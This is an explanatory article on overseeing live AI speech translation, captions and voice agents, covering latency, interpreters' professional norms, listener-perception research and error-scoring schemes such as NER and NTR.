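# Overseeing live AI output that reaches its audience before anyone can check it

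## Why live AI output cannot be checked first

Live output is speech or text that an AI system delivers to people while it is still producing it. Examples include simultaneous speech translation, live captions, voice agents that answer company telephone lines, and chatbot answers that appear on the screen a few words at a time. People can check most other AI output before it is used. An editor can read a drafted letter before it is mailed, and a programmer can read generated code before running it. But live output reaches its audience before anyone can judge it. Oversight, meaning whatever people do to keep faulty output from reaching an audience or from doing harm once it has, must therefore happen at some other point.

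### Speech and on-screen text

If a synthetic voice announces the wrong date, the system can correct it only by saying more, whereas it can change text on a screen after the text appears. Uberti and Malkani (2026), who helped build ChatGPT's voice mode at OpenAI, describe an example in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*. While the audio continues, the newest message in the on-screen transcript stays provisional, and its wording, its timing and even the speaker's name attached to it can change as more speech arrives.

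Designers often give up this apparent safety advantage of text, because people dislike reading captions that rewrite themselves. *AlignAtt4LLM* (2026) presents a translation system for the yearly contest of IWSLT, a conference on spoken language translation. The contest allows systems to retranslate earlier text, but this one only adds new text, to avoid flicker that could disrupt people who are following along. The translation company DeepL also tries to minimize flicker. The sample code in OpenAI's developer guide *Realtime translation* adds each new piece of text to the end of the subtitles and never changes what is already there. Whoever plans the oversight of a particular product therefore has to find out whether its captions can change after display. Even where they do, the correction helps only viewers who look at the line again.

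### Where the seconds go

AI interpreting, which some researchers call machine interpreting, is live machine translation of speech into either speech or text. If an AI system interpreted a 60-minute public health briefing into one other language at 130 words a minute, the audience would receive 7,800 words. That is 312 segments of 25 words, or a sentence or two each, and each segment would take about eleven and a half seconds to say.

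Suppose the official, speaking at the same pace, says, "Adults over sixty-five should not take the second dose before the fifteenth of March." The sentence lasts about six and a half seconds. The older design, which is still common, translates it in three steps. Speech recognition turns the audio into text, a translation model translates that text into the other language, and a speech synthesiser reads the translation aloud.

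The system in *AlignAtt4LLM* covers the first two steps. It outputs nothing until it has two seconds of audio. In that time the official says four words, "Adults over sixty-five should", and has yet to say "not". The system takes in audio in fixed pieces of 0.85 seconds in its faster setting and 1.5 seconds in its slower one, or roughly two or three words. With each piece, the recogniser updates its transcript, a second model marks when each word began and ended, and the system then prompts the translation model once to continue its text. Much of the delay up to this point is time spent waiting for audio. Computing time adds to the delay, and the contest reports delay both with and without it.

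Word order can lengthen the delay. A German official would put the verb "take" at the end of this sentence, so a system translating into English would have to wait about six seconds for the verb or guess it. DeepL has attributed the lag in its own product to differences in word order, according to The Next Web's *DeepL launches real-time voice-to-voice translation in 40+ languages*.

Speaking the translation then takes more time. If the translation is wordier than the original, the system falls further behind with every sentence. In *Real-time speech-to-speech translation*, Google engineers Misiunas and Ablavatski (2025) put the total delay of such chains at four to five seconds and point out that errors accumulate from stage to stage. If the recogniser hears "fifth" for "fifteenth", the model translates the error, and the wrong date comes out in a clear and confident voice. Research systems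 can start sooner. *SimulU* (2026) reports a delay of one to two seconds in most cases for an experimental speech-to-speech system, though that figure counts only the wait for the first sound.

The newer design replaces the chain with a single model that takes in speech and produces speech. Misiunas and Ablavatski built theirs to run two seconds behind the speaker, plus computing time. They found that a longer delay improved the translation by giving the model more context, but they kept two seconds as the standard for conversation. Google put the model into its Meet video calls and its Pixel 10 phones. It followed with a broader model in June 2026, and Google's *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate* promised continuous speech in more than 70 languages, "just a few seconds behind the speaker". A month earlier, OpenAI had released a rival that takes in more than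 70 languages and speaks 13, according to OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026). On 26 November 2026 DeepL released Aure v2, which it says halves the median delay of its predecessor. DeepL published neither the delay in seconds nor its testing method, according to EconoTimes' *DeepL Launches Aure v2, Says Median Translation Delay Fell 50%* (2026).

Chains are still used, however. *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task* (2026) describes a chain that was entered in that year's IWSLT contest partly because chains had achieved the best results in 2025. Google's phones also use a chain to cover more languages than the single model can.

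A chain is easier to oversee because it produces two texts, the transcript and the translation, before the voice starts, and software can inspect either. The single models from Google and OpenAI also produce text, but alongside the sound, so it gives little or no warning. A check could have run in some of the seconds that the newer systems save.

If a person had to approve each segment before release, the audience would wait nearly eighteen seconds to hear its first word. The reviewer would need eleven and a half seconds for the segment to finish and about six more to read its 25 words at an ordinary 240 words a minute. This doesn't include time to compare the text with the original or fix anything. The reviewer would also have to do this 312 times, while the next segment was already coming in.

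An eighteen-second delay is possible, and a one-way broadcast might tolerate it. A briefing with questions could not, because reporters who followed the original would be on to the next question while everyone else was still listening to the last answer. Even a shorter lag disrupts a conversation. Misiunas and Ablavatski observe that four or five seconds already force people to take turns. "Cannot be checked first" therefore means that a person cannot check the output first and still keep it live. Software is faster, and OpenAI already runs classifiers that can halt a live session, but they screen for harmful content and would not catch a wrong date.

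### Interpreters as the closest precedent

Conference interpreters have worked under this constraint for generations. They interpret a speech while it is still going on, and the audience listens through earphones. Researchers call the delay between a speaker's words and the interpreter's rendering of them the ear-voice span. *Toward Machine Interpreting* (Sperber, de Seyssel and colleagues, 2025), a review of the interpreting literature by researchers at Apple, cites averages of two to five seconds. *Defining maximum acceptable latency of AI-enhanced CAI tools* (2022) gives a usual average of two to three seconds, with a peak of ten. Machine delays fall in much the same range, but the comparison is loose because ear-voice span depends on which words the researcher pairs up and, according to *Modeling Perceived Promptness in Simultaneous Interpreting from Quality, Structure, and Timing Signals*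 (2026), work on machine translation uses its own delay measures.

An interpreter's lag behind the speaker is a compromise, for reasons that partly apply to AI. An interpreter who follows too closely hasn't heard enough and produces stilted sentences and mistakes, while one who lags too far starts to forget what the speaker said, falls further behind, and then rushes. A machine can easily remember the last ten seconds, but waiting for more context still delays its output.

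The immediacy of interpreting limits the scope for repair or revision, a point Sperber and colleagues trace back to the interpreting scholar Otto Kade, writing in 1968. Fantinuoli (2026), in *Bridging the Usability Gap*, defines machine interpreting as speech-to-speech translation with two distinguishing features, immediacy and interactional embeddedness. Immediacy means that the system produces its output in real time, for immediate use, "without the possibility of post-editing or revision". Interactional embeddedness means that the system works inside a live event, such as a negotiation or a medical consultation, where people would traditionally have called in a human interpreter, and that its output has to keep the exchange going. Consecutive interpreting, in which the speaker pauses and the interpreter then translates the whole turn, has both features. Machine dubbing of a finished film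 is also speech-to-speech translation, but it lacks both.

The listeners are also in the same position. They wear earphones because they can't follow the original, so they probably won't notice when a fluent sentence has the wrong meaning.

The precedent has limits. A human interpreter who mishears can ask the speaker to repeat, tell the audience that a figure is uncertain, or even refuse to work if the sound is too poor. Fantinuoli argues that current systems have no such layer of error management. When the audio is unclear, they typically speak the most probable version with no sign of doubt. This is an argument rather than a test result, and products differ. But many of an interpreter's safeguards are personal habits, so anyone applying the profession's practices to a machine would have to build those safeguards separately.

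### A live system with no speaker to translate

Some live output has no original behind it. For example, a clinic might put a voice agent on its phone line to answer patients' questions from the clinic's documents, such as when they can come in or whether they may eat before a blood test. This is close to existing practice. In OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), a customer describes using the company's voice model for conversations with patients, from booking an appointment to navigating care.

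In the briefing, a checker can compare each segment with what the official said. On the clinic's line, a checker can only compare answers with the documents, which may not cover the caller's question. Somebody in the room at the briefing may also know both languages and notice that a date has changed, but nobody else is listening to the caller's conversation.

There is also less time for a check. Uberti and Malkani aimed for a response in under a second, because people take turns that quickly in ordinary conversation. In their design, the voice model handles the conversation itself but passes harder questions to a slower, more capable model, and it can keep talking to the caller for a moment until the answer comes back. A check on that answer could fit into the wait, but what the voice model says itself would still go out unchecked. An interpreting system has no such wait, since the official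 at the briefing keeps talking.

### Before, during and after the session

People can oversee either system at three points. Before the session, they have time to decide whether AI should do the job at all and to test it. OpenAI advises developers to test with real audio and bilingual reviewers, and to include names, numbers, dates, fast speech and people talking over each other. Where exact terms matter, it suggests building a fixed set of test cases before launch. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026) warns that the model's language detection can struggle with non-native accents, which the organisers of a briefing would want to know if the official has one. The clinic can also correct the documents its agent uses to answer questions. But no test before the session can cover the particular sentence the official will say.

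During the session, oversight works on a scale of seconds. Software can briefly hold back finished output (the length of that hold is the buffer), and a supervisor can listen along, cut the sound or bring in a human interpreter. These measures can reduce exposure, the amount of faulty output that the audience receives before someone stops or corrects it. A supervisor at the briefing who needs ten seconds to notice an error and mute the voice lets through about 22 words, which is most of a segment.

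After delivery, the mistake has already reached people, but the organisers can still find it, send out a correction and change the system before the next briefing. They now have time to check, and 312 segments are few enough for a bilingual reviewer to go through in full or sample. For this review, the organisers need to keep the audio and every version of the captions, with the times at which each appeared. ChatGPT's voice mode keeps two versions of a conversation, a provisional one for the screen and a settled one for the logs. If a captioning system did the same and an auditor saw only the settled text, the auditor would miss a wrong date that had been on the screen for three seconds.

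## What interpreters' quality norms require and what listeners can judge

Checking live output requires a standard, and interpreters already have one. Part of it is written in codes of conduct, and the rest is shared habit. Scholars call its rules norms. A norm is a common idea of how to do a job properly, held strongly enough that people object when someone departs from it.

Andrew Chesterman, a translation scholar, sorted these norms into two groups in *Memes of Translation* (1997). Expectancy norms are the audience's ideas of what a translation should be like, such as that it should read smoothly. Professional norms govern how the translator works, and Chesterman names three. The translator should be loyal to the author, the client and the reader; make the communication succeed as well as it can; and keep the right kind of likeness between the translation and its source.

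Chesterman was thinking mainly of written translation, but the distinction fits the health briefing well. The audience expects a clear voice in its own language, and anyone wearing earphones can tell whether the voice is clear. The likeness norm requires the date listeners hear to match the date the official gave, and only someone who also follows the original can tell whether it does. Chesterman treats professional norms as subordinate to expectations, since professionals work as they do to give audiences what they want. Audiences can hold professionals to those norms without outside checks only as long as they notice when they aren't getting what they want.

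### What interpreters and listeners want

Hildegund Bühler ran the first survey of interpreting quality criteria in 1986. Forty-seven members of AIIC, the International Association of Conference Interpreters, rated 16 criteria from "highly important" to "irrelevant", as they would apply them when sponsoring a new member. According to Pöchhacker's *Quality Research Revisited*, 96% gave the top rating to "sense consistency with original message", which means that the interpretation conveys what the speaker meant. Logical cohesion came next (83%), followed by two qualities of the interpreter that listeners cannot hear, reliability (81%) and thorough preparation (73%).

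Bühler assumed that listeners would want much the same as interpreters. Ingrid Kurz doubted it. In surveys published between 1989 and 1996, she asked about eight of the criteria, surveying 47 delegates at a medical conference, 29 at a conference on quality control and 48 at a Council of Europe meeting. The table compares the interpreters with the medical delegates.

| Criterion | AIIC members rating it "highly important" | Medical delegates rating it "highly important" |
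|---|---|---|
| Sense consistency with the original | 96% | 84% |
| Logical cohesion | 83% | 74% |
| Correct terminology | 49% | 45% |
| Fluency | 49% | 30% |
| Correct grammar | 48% | 11% |
| Completeness | 47% | 37% |
| Pleasant voice | 28% | 17% |
| Native accent | 23% | 11% |

The delegates were less demanding than the interpreters, especially on grammar, but both groups ranked meaning first and accent last or nearly last. When Pöchhacker reanalysed Kurz's data, he found no significant difference between her three audiences on sense consistency. They did differ on completeness, which 56% of the Council of Europe delegates called highly important, against 37% of the doctors and 21% of the engineers. Some of that gap may come from the language of the questionnaire. The Council of Europe delegates had only an English version, and at the other two conferences people who answered in English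 rated completeness higher than those who answered in German.

These samples are small. Nobody knows how many questionnaires Kurz handed out, and AIIC has remarked that people still cite Bühler's "barely four dozen responses" as the view of its members. But the ranking has held up fairly well. In Delia Chiaro and Giuseppe Nocella's 2004 web survey, 286 interpreters again ranked consistency with the original highest and voice and accent lowest.

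AIIC paid for a much broader survey of users, which Peter Moser published as *Expectations of users of conference interpretation* (1996). According to Kurz's *Conference Interpreting* (2001), 94 AIIC interpreters conducted 201 interviews at 84 meetings. The expectation users most often named unprompted was faithfulness to the original. They also disliked long pauses, monotonous delivery and interpreters who lagged behind. At almost every type of meeting, they preferred an interpreter who concentrated on essentials to one who rendered everything. The interviewers were interpreters themselves, which may have influenced some answers.

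A smaller Polish survey that Kurz describes separated speakers' answers from listeners'. Both groups cared more about content than form, and wrong terminology annoyed them most. After that, speakers minded inexact renderings of what they had said, while listeners minded unfinished sentences and bad grammar, which they could hear for themselves.

Listeners want accuracy more than anything else on the list, but no survey of preferences can show whether they can recognise it.

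### What the codes demand

The written codes turn the same priorities into duties. The *Model Code of Professional Responsibility for Interpreters in the Judiciary*, published by the National Center for State Courts in the United States, obliges court interpreters to work "without altering, omitting, or adding anything to what is stated or written". Its commentary includes a "duty to correct any error of interpretation" that the interpreter discovers during the proceeding. Interpreters must also "assess at all times their ability to deliver their services" and tell the judge at once about any reservations about their ability. They should decline a case if its language or subject is likely to be beyond them.

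*National Standards of Practice for Interpreters in Health Care*, issued by the National Council on Interpreting in Health Care in 2005, requires medical interpreters to render everything "without adding, omitting, or substituting", the three basic ways to depart from a source. Interpreters must also correct their own mistakes and disclose "skill limitations with respect to particular assignments". An interpreter who meets an unfamiliar technical term should ask for an explanation before going on.

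The 2012 version of AIIC's code focuses on the conditions of the job. Members "shall not accept any assignment for which they are not qualified", and they must try to secure adequate sound and a view of the room. For accuracy, Kurz cites the interpreting scholar Karla Déjean Le Féal's summary of the profession's aims. The interpretation should have "the same cognitive content" as the original, be equally clear and precise, and affect its listeners as the speech affects the speaker's own audience.

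That gives a conference interpreter much more freedom than a court interpreter. Fantinuoli describes how professionals silently correct a speaker's slip of the tongue or condense detail that would overload the listener, and he counts this as faithfulness to what the speaker meant. A court interpreter who corrected or condensed a witness's testimony in this way would breach the model code, because the slip may be evidence. If the official at the briefing says "sixty-five, sorry, seventy-five", a conference interpreter would serve the audience well by saying only "seventy-five", but an auditor who applied the court rule would mark that as an omission.

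Many of these duties also depend on things only the interpreter knows, such as whether she misheard a number or is hearing a term for the first time. The codes assign these duties to her because nobody else in the room can carry them out.

### What listeners can and cannot hear

Kurz gathers several reasons for doubting listeners' verdicts. Most listeners can't follow the original, so they judge what the researcher Daniel Gile calls the packaging. They also attend closely only to the parts that matter to them, and Gile points out that they may therefore be pleased with a meeting where the interpreters thought they had done badly. Other listeners make the opposite mistake and blame the interpreter when the speaker was unclear. But Anna-Riitta Vuorikoski found that Finnish delegates often understood English and used the interpretation as a support, and a listener like that could catch a wrong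 date.

In *Intonation in the production and perception of simultaneous interpretation*, Shlesinger (1994) compared interpreters' speech with reading aloud and found that interpreters pause in unusual places and stress words that speakers would normally leave unstressed. She then tested how these features affect what listeners understand and remember. Fantinuoli cites her work as evidence that the rhythm and melody of speech affect comprehension and perceived accuracy whatever the content. However, she set out to measure comprehension and recall, and listeners can understand and remember a sentence even if it is false.

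Ángela Collados Aís, of the University of Granada, tested how people judge quality in a laboratory experiment published in 1998. She prepared interpretations of a German speech, some in a monotonous voice and some in a lively one, and planted errors of meaning in some of them. Kurz reports that people generally rated the lively versions with errors above the monotonous versions without any. This result matters most for oversight because the listeners preferred the interpretation that misinformed them.

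Later results are more mixed. *Quality Assessment and Intonation in Simultaneous Interpreting* (Collados Aís, 2016) acknowledges that a replication did not confirm the finding on intonation, but cites other experiments that did. It also describes a 2008 test in which ten language professors and eight final-year interpreting students heard the same interpretation twice, once with its intonation flattened. On a five-point scale, the lively version scored more than three points higher than the flat one for intonation, as expected. For accurate transmission, it scored only 0.17 points higher among those who heard it first, and no higher among the others. However, listeners rated the interpreter about a point higher for reliability in the lively version, and between 0.78 and 1.56 points higher overall.

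The participants were right to give both versions the same accuracy score, since the words were identical. But all 18 worked with languages for a living, and even they thought an interpreter was more reliable when the delivery was lively. *The impact of fluency on the subjective assessment of interpreting quality* (Rennert, 2010) reports a possible link between how fluent an interpretation seems and how accurate users believe the interpreter to be. Together, the experiments make it likely that delivery affects trust, but it is much less clear from them how far delivery affects accuracy ratings when users are asked about accuracy separately.

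Some evidence, though, suggests that viewers can judge accuracy. *Quality assessment in interlingual live subtitling* (Romero-Fresco and Pöchhacker, 2017) cites Polish research in which viewers' impressions of live captions agreed well with a formal error score with a pass mark of 98% accuracy. Those captions were in the same language as the speech, and some caption errors are obvious. A viewer who reads "hell of even" where the speaker said "Halloween" knows that something has gone wrong. Other errors are harder to notice. In one example from the paper, a speaker calls the US the big question and wonders whether it will slip into recession, but the captions omit the mention of the US. The captions then seem to be about a British recession, and deaf viewers would believe them because the sentence still makes sense.

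Errors of that sort are the ones an overseer most needs to find, and satisfied listeners won't report them, so audience satisfaction cannot replace checking the output against its source. Satisfaction may be an even worse guide when the interpreter is a machine, because listeners notice when a human interpreter in difficulty hesitates or leaves a sentence unfinished, as often happens, but a synthetic voice usually gives no such sign. Nobody has measured how much this misleads audiences. Braun and Singureanu (2026) warn in *AI, technology and the spoken word* that users may miss errors and judge on fluency, and they call research on how audiences receive AI interpreting a critical need.

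Asking the audience is still worthwhile. Fantinuoli describes the opposite failure, which he calls the accuracy illusion. A system scores well on benchmarks, but in the meeting it runs two turns behind and cannot work out what "this proposal" refers to, until everyone gives up and speaks English. Listeners would report that at once, and their complaints are good evidence of trouble. But an overseer can infer very little about accuracy from a lack of complaints.

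### A survey of the people who buy the service

In a survey published in June 2026 by Wordly, a company that sells AI translation for events, 66% of respondents rated the quality of AI translation and captioning above that of human interpreters (Tarre, 2026, *Enterprise event pros favour AI translation over humans*). The firm Dimensional Research questioned 205 people in the United States and Britain who were responsible for multilingual meetings at organisations with more than 1,000 employees. Among frequent users of AI translation, 79% preferred it, compared with 61% of occasional users.

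The survey measures the opinions of buyers, 88% of whom said they used AI interpretation. Nobody compared any output with its source, and the respondents answered as organisers, who may not have listened to the translation or understood both languages. The higher figure among frequent users could mean that people come to like the product with experience, or equally that those who disliked it stopped using it. Organisers also have other reasons to be pleased, since 95% agreed that AI is easier and more affordable to deploy. Braun and Singureanu note that commissioners tend to care about efficiency, users about clarity and interpreters about fidelity, so "better quality" may mean something different to each group.

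A survey of this design would give the same result whether the translated dates were right or wrong, so it can't help anyone decide whether the health briefing is safe. The 66% could still be right, and AI may well have served many of those meetings better than the interpreters their organisers could otherwise have found.

### Whether a machine can interpret at all

Some scholars would object to holding a machine to interpreters' norms because, in their view, what it does isn't interpreting. According to Fantinuoli, Franz Pöchhacker argues that interpreting requires embodiment, meaning a person who is physically present and takes in the situation as people do. Pöchhacker's own article, *Is machine interpreting interpreting?* (2024), is milder. It proposes three dimensions, agency, embodiment and immediacy, each of which can be more or less prominent in a given case. On that model, lacking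 a body makes what a machine does less like human interpreting but doesn't rule it out as interpreting by definition.

Fantinuoli replies that interpreting depends on taking part in the interaction, which doesn't strictly require a body. A system would need to draw on more than the words, such as gestures, slides and who is addressing whom. It would also need agency, which he defines functionally as the ability to respond to its surroundings, act without prompting and adjust to what happens. He doesn't claim that it has intentions or is conscious. He concedes that current systems have these properties only partly, so his reply defends a kind of system that nobody has built yet.

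For oversight, responsibility matters more than the body. Anja Rütten, a professor of interpreting in Cologne, includes "taking responsibility" in what the human act of interpreting implies (Rütten, 2026, in *Machine interpreting*). She doesn't think machines interpret, though she uses the term because everybody else does. She quotes the definition of "interpret" in the international standard ISO 23155, which mentions only conveying meaning and register from one language to another. A machine could meet that definition. But a system might satisfy ISO, and even Fantinuoli, without anybody in the booth to answer for a wrong date.

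### Which norms carry over, and whom they bind

A court can stop hiring an interpreter, and AIIC can expel a member, but neither sanction can give a translation model a reason to be careful. Norms that work by giving someone such a reason therefore have to bind the operator, the organisation that puts the system in front of an audience. In the running examples, the operator is the health department or the clinic.

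Accuracy is the easiest norm to apply to AI output, because it is a property of the output and a bilingual reviewer can test for it. The operator still has to choose between the court's version of accuracy and the conference interpreter's, and should do so before the session. A health department might reasonably demand that every dose, age and date come through in full while allowing the system to shorten the welcoming remarks. On the clinic's phone line there is no speaker to be faithful to, so the rule against additions matters most. If the clinic's documents don't cover fasting before a particular blood test, the agent should not make up an answer.

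Interpreters' duty to correct errors applies only partly to AI systems. The duty begins when the interpreter discovers a mistake, but a system that never rechecks its output against the source can't detect its mistakes. The operator has to add software or a person who can notice errors and trigger corrections. The audience would probably tolerate the interruption. Kurz cites a study by Dörte Andres in which 49 potential users of consecutive interpreting found self-corrections less irritating than incomplete sentences.

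The vendor and the operator can learn before the session that a system handles a certain accent poorly, and they have a duty to disclose this limit to the audience. Doubt about a particular word arises during the session, and only the system can signal it in time. Fantinuoli sketches an instruction for the system to paraphrase cautiously and add a hedge such as "approximately", or leave the doubtful words out, if the speech recogniser's confidence falls below 0.75 or the estimated translation quality falls below 0.6. He offers it as an illustration, and the thresholds would need testing.

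An AI interpreter that hedges when it is unsure can break the codes' rules against additions and omissions. Suppose an official gives a deadline and the system, unsure of the date, says "before approximately the fifteenth of March". Listeners will think the official was vague, so the hedge is an addition in the official's name. Dropping the date would be an omission. A human interpreter avoids both by making clear whose doubt it is, for example by saying that the interpreter did not catch the date. A machine could do the same if its designers kept its own remarks distinct from the speaker's.

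The duty to decline unsuitable work, as the codes state it, doesn't carry over to a translation system. The system runs when somebody switches it on and doesn't weigh the assignment against its own abilities, as an interpreter would. The operator has to refuse instead, but saves money by going ahead. An interpreter also loses a fee by declining, but her code and reputation give her reasons to do so. The nearest substitute is a named person at the health department who decides beforehand whether the briefing is suitable, has the authority to say no, and answers for the decision.

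The vendor needs binding obligations too, because it controls the model and knows its test results. A qualified interpreter keeps her qualification from one assignment to the next, but a vendor can replace the model behind a product between two briefings. The health department's contract should require notice of any such change, so that the department can test the new model before the official speaks again.

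## How errors are classified and scored

An auditor who compares the health briefing with its translation sentence by sentence will find differences almost everywhere. Most will be harmless, because no two languages express things in the same way. The auditor needs a way to classify the differences and a rule for how much each one counts. Interpreting researchers have been classifying them since the late 1960s and broadly agree on the main types. They agree much less on the scoring, which determines whether a system passes.

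### Omissions, additions and substitutions

In 1969 the psychologist David Gerver, who studied how the speed of a speech affects interpreters, published a scheme for comparing their output with the original. Pio's *The Relation Between ST Delivery Rate and Quality in Simultaneous Interpretation* describes Gerver's experiment, in which ten professional interpreters heard passages at speeds from 95 to 164 words a minute. Five interpreted the passages and five repeated them in the same language. Gerver counted omitted words, phrases and stretches of eight words or more, as well as substituted and corrected words and phrases. The counts rose in every category as the speech got faster.

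Gerver called these events "discontinuities". Romero-Fresco and Pöchhacker explain that he had adapted his categories from a study of people repeating speech word for word. Gerver wanted a broader term than "error" because an interpreter has to change the words, so a substitution may be good, and because a correction is an improvement. But an interpreter who says "the fifth, sorry, the fifteenth of March" produces one discontinuity, the same number as one who says "the fifth" and moves on, leaving the audience with the wrong date.

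Pio objects that Gerver treated every deletion as an error, even when the interpreter may have left something out on purpose to make the translation clearer. Her own scheme counts an omission as an error only if it removes basic information.

Henri Barik, working at the same time, reduced the kinds to three. Barik (2002), in *Simultaneous interpretation*, a reprint of a 1975 article, says an interpreter can omit, add or substitute material. He considered a substitution a possible error only if it differed considerably from the original. Alonso-Bacigalupe (2023), in *Joining Forces for Quality Assessment in Simultaneous Interpreting*, calls Barik's work probably the earliest attempt to measure interpreting quality objectively, and notes that it ignored diction, hesitation and the quality of the language.

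The three kinds are still used, but Barik's subtypes are disputed. *The Impact of Non-Native English on Omissions in Simultaneous Interpreting* (Kıncal, 2020) lists Barik's four subtypes of omission. In a skipping omission, the interpreter drops a word or short phrase and little meaning is lost. In a comprehension omission, the interpreter leaves out a larger piece because they didn't understand it or couldn't interpret it. A delay omission happens when the interpreter has fallen behind, and a compounding omission happens when the interpreter merges several parts of the original and keeps the gist.

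Romero-Fresco and Pöchhacker call this subdivision "misguided". It sorts errors by the size of the omission, its probable cause and its severity at the same time. Suppose a speaker warns that adults over sixty-five should not take the second dose before the fifteenth of March, and the interpreter leaves out "over sixty-five". The missing phrase is short, which suggests skipping, but too much meaning is lost for the error to count as skipping. The auditor would then have to guess whether the interpreter had misunderstood or had fallen behind.

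The cause of an error is still worth recording, in a separate column from its type and severity. Kıncal had eight students interpret a speech, the first half read by a North American and the second by a West African with a strong accent. Comprehension omissions rose from 10 to 71, while delay omissions hardly changed (24 and 22). Everyone heard the accented half last, so tiredness may have contributed, but the pattern suggests that the students omitted more because they couldn't understand the speaker, not because they fell behind. The total number of omissions would not have shown this. With AI interpreting, an auditor can often find the cause in the logs, for instance by checking whether the words "over sixty-five" appear in the transcript.

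Researchers also disagree about whether an omission is a mistake. Korpal, in *Omission in simultaneous interpreting as a deliberate act*, contrasts scholars such as Barik, who see omissions as mistakes or a last resort under overload, with others who see them as conscious decisions. Anthony Pym, who is in the second group, distinguishes high-risk from low-risk omissions by what the communication is meant to achieve. An auditor can apply Pym's distinction to a machine without deciding whether the omission was deliberate, for example by classifying a dropped "as I said earlier" as low-risk and a dropped "over sixty-five" as high-risk.

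### Errors that could harm a patient

Flores and colleagues (2003) made risk part of how they classified errors in *Errors in medical interpretation and their potential clinical consequences in pediatric encounters*. They taped 13 hospital clinic visits with interpreting between English and Spanish. Professionals interpreted at six of the visits. At the others, the interpreters included nurses, social workers and a patient's 11-year-old sibling.

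The researchers found 396 errors, about 30 a visit. Omissions made up 52%, substitutions 13% and additions 8%. Another 16% were "false fluency", in which the interpreter used a wrong or non-existent word as though it were correct, and 10% were "editorialization", in which the interpreter presented their own views as the speaker's.

The researchers then judged that 63% of the errors could have a clinical consequence. The share was 77% among the untrained interpreters' errors and 53% among the professionals'. One interpreter left out questions about drug allergies. Another told a mother to put amoxicillin, an antibiotic that children swallow, into her child's ears. These are judgements about potential harm, made from transcripts of only 13 visits, but they separate an omitted allergy question from an omitted "good morning", which sorting errors by type does not.

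The harm may also reach people who never heard the interpretation. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two AI products that listen to a medical visit and write the clinical note. Of 20 interpreter errors in simulated visits, the first product repeated 11 in the note and the second repeated 12. Ten of the errors misrendered the patient, and the first product repeated eight of these and the second all ten. The other ten misrendered the clinician, and the products repeated only three and two of them, presumably because they could rely on the clinician's own words. A doctor who later read the note would have no reason to suspect the interpreter.

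### From word counts to NER and NTR

Scoring methods for live captions grew out of speech recognition. Engineers count the words that a recogniser deleted, inserted or replaced, subtract that count from the number of words spoken, and divide the result by the number spoken. Romero-Fresco and Martinez give an example in *A Comparative Study of Accuracy in Live Subtitling*, where the software turns a six-word question about whole wheat flour into one about a "hole" and a "flower". It makes five errors, so the score is about 17%.

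This method penalises sensible editing too heavily. Romero-Fresco and Pöchhacker give the example of a rambling remark, full of "you know" and "I mean", which a captioner reduces to its two points. The viewer loses nothing, but the captions score 52%. A later American formula weighted errors by type but still used no human judgement, and its scores could be far too high. It would give 99.95% to the captions that left out the US and so made an American recession sound British.

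The NER model, which Romero-Fresco introduced in 2011, returns to human judgement. It was designed for respeaking, the usual way of captioning live television at the time. A respeaker listens to the programme and repeats it clearly to speech recognition software, which produces the captions. N is the number of words in the captions. E stands for edition errors, where the respeaker leaves out or changes something, and R for recognition errors, where the software gets the respeaker's words wrong.

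The model has three grades of error, which Romero-Fresco and Martinez trace to comments by deaf viewers. One viewer could easily see through some errors and said, "I'm deaf, not stupid." Another joked about having become bilingual in English and "teletext", the garbled language of captions. A third said that some errors were not errors "but lies". The NTR model, which Romero-Fresco and Pöchhacker published in 2017 for captions in a different language from the speech, keeps the three grades but renames two.

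| What the audience gets | NER's name | NTR's name | Points deducted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The meaning, with a small loss or an obvious slip | Minor | Minor | 0.25 |
| A gap, or words that make no sense | Standard | Major | 0.5 |
| A plausible but false meaning | Serious | Critical | 1 |

NTR also replaces edition errors with translation errors (T), because in translation nobody can reliably separate deliberate editing from an accidental change of meaning. Translation errors are either content errors, which are divided into Barik's three kinds, or form errors, which concern correctness (such as grammar and terminology) or style. Form errors can be minor or major but never critical, because an error that gives the audience a false meaning counts as a content error.

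An auditor lines up a transcript of the source with the output and divides both into idea units. An idea unit is a short stretch of speech that expresses one thought, typically in about seven words. Independent units make sense by themselves, as a sentence does, while dependent units add when, where or how. Where the wording differs but no information is lost, or the output is clearer, the auditor marks an "effective edition" and deducts nothing. The auditor gives every other difference an origin (T or R), a type and a grade.

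If the captions for the warning about the second dose print "march" without a capital, the error is minor. If the whole sentence is missing, the error is major. If the date becomes the fifth, or "over sixty-five" disappears so that the warning seems to cover all adults, the error is critical.

The auditor adds up the points and works out the accuracy rate:

accuracy rate = (N − T − R) ÷ N × 100

Both models require an accuracy rate of at least 98%. They also require a written assessment of matters outside the formula, such as delay and the effective editions. If the assessment and the rate conflict, the assessment takes precedence.

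N is the number of words delivered, so wordiness raises the score. A 150-word translation with three points of error scores 98%, but a padded 200-word version with the same errors scores 98.5%.

### Using the scheme on a machine

Although NTR was made for captions, Alonso-Bacigalupe argues for using it on simultaneous interpreting, and Braun and Singureanu have applied it to AI interpreting. The grades carry over easily, but the division between recognition and translation needs more care. A respeaker translates before the software recognises the speech, whereas an AI chain recognises the speech first and then translates the resulting text, including any recognition errors.

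*Machine interpreting competitiveness* (Ding, 2026) examined the causes of major errors after scoring them. If a Chinese sentence reflected a mistake in the system's English transcript, the two raters attributed the error to speech recognition. On part of a prepared speech, they attributed four of the best system's five major errors to recognition. On part of an unscripted interview, they attributed only 18% of the same system's major errors to it. A better microphone might therefore reduce the errors on the speech but would do little for the interview. Ding cautions that a system may not translate from the transcript it displays, which is a serious doubt for single speech-to-speech models.

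When output is spoken, the synthetic voice is a third source of errors. Interpreters from the World Health Organization (WHO) tested a commercial system on speeches from the 2024 World Health Assembly and found significant differences between its written and spoken output. WHO's *Report on WORDLY AI Interpretation* describes a Spanish speech in which the speaker attributed terrorist attacks to Hamas. The system's transcription named the US instead, while the Arabic voice said "Ifer", which means nothing. Under NTR's definitions, the error would be critical for someone reading the transcription and major for someone listening. An auditor therefore has to score the version the audience received. WHO's graders always worked from the audio.

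The grade also depends on who is listening. In *Automatic Labelling of Speech Translation Errors*, Macháček, Züfle and Klejch (2026) define a critical error as a mistranslation that changes the meaning and that the listener cannot correct. They grade a mistranslated name or term as minor if a knowledgeable listener could work out what was meant, and they told their annotators to keep the typical audience in mind. A garbled drug name might be minor at a conference of pharmacists and critical at a public briefing, so the operator should describe the audience before anyone starts grading.

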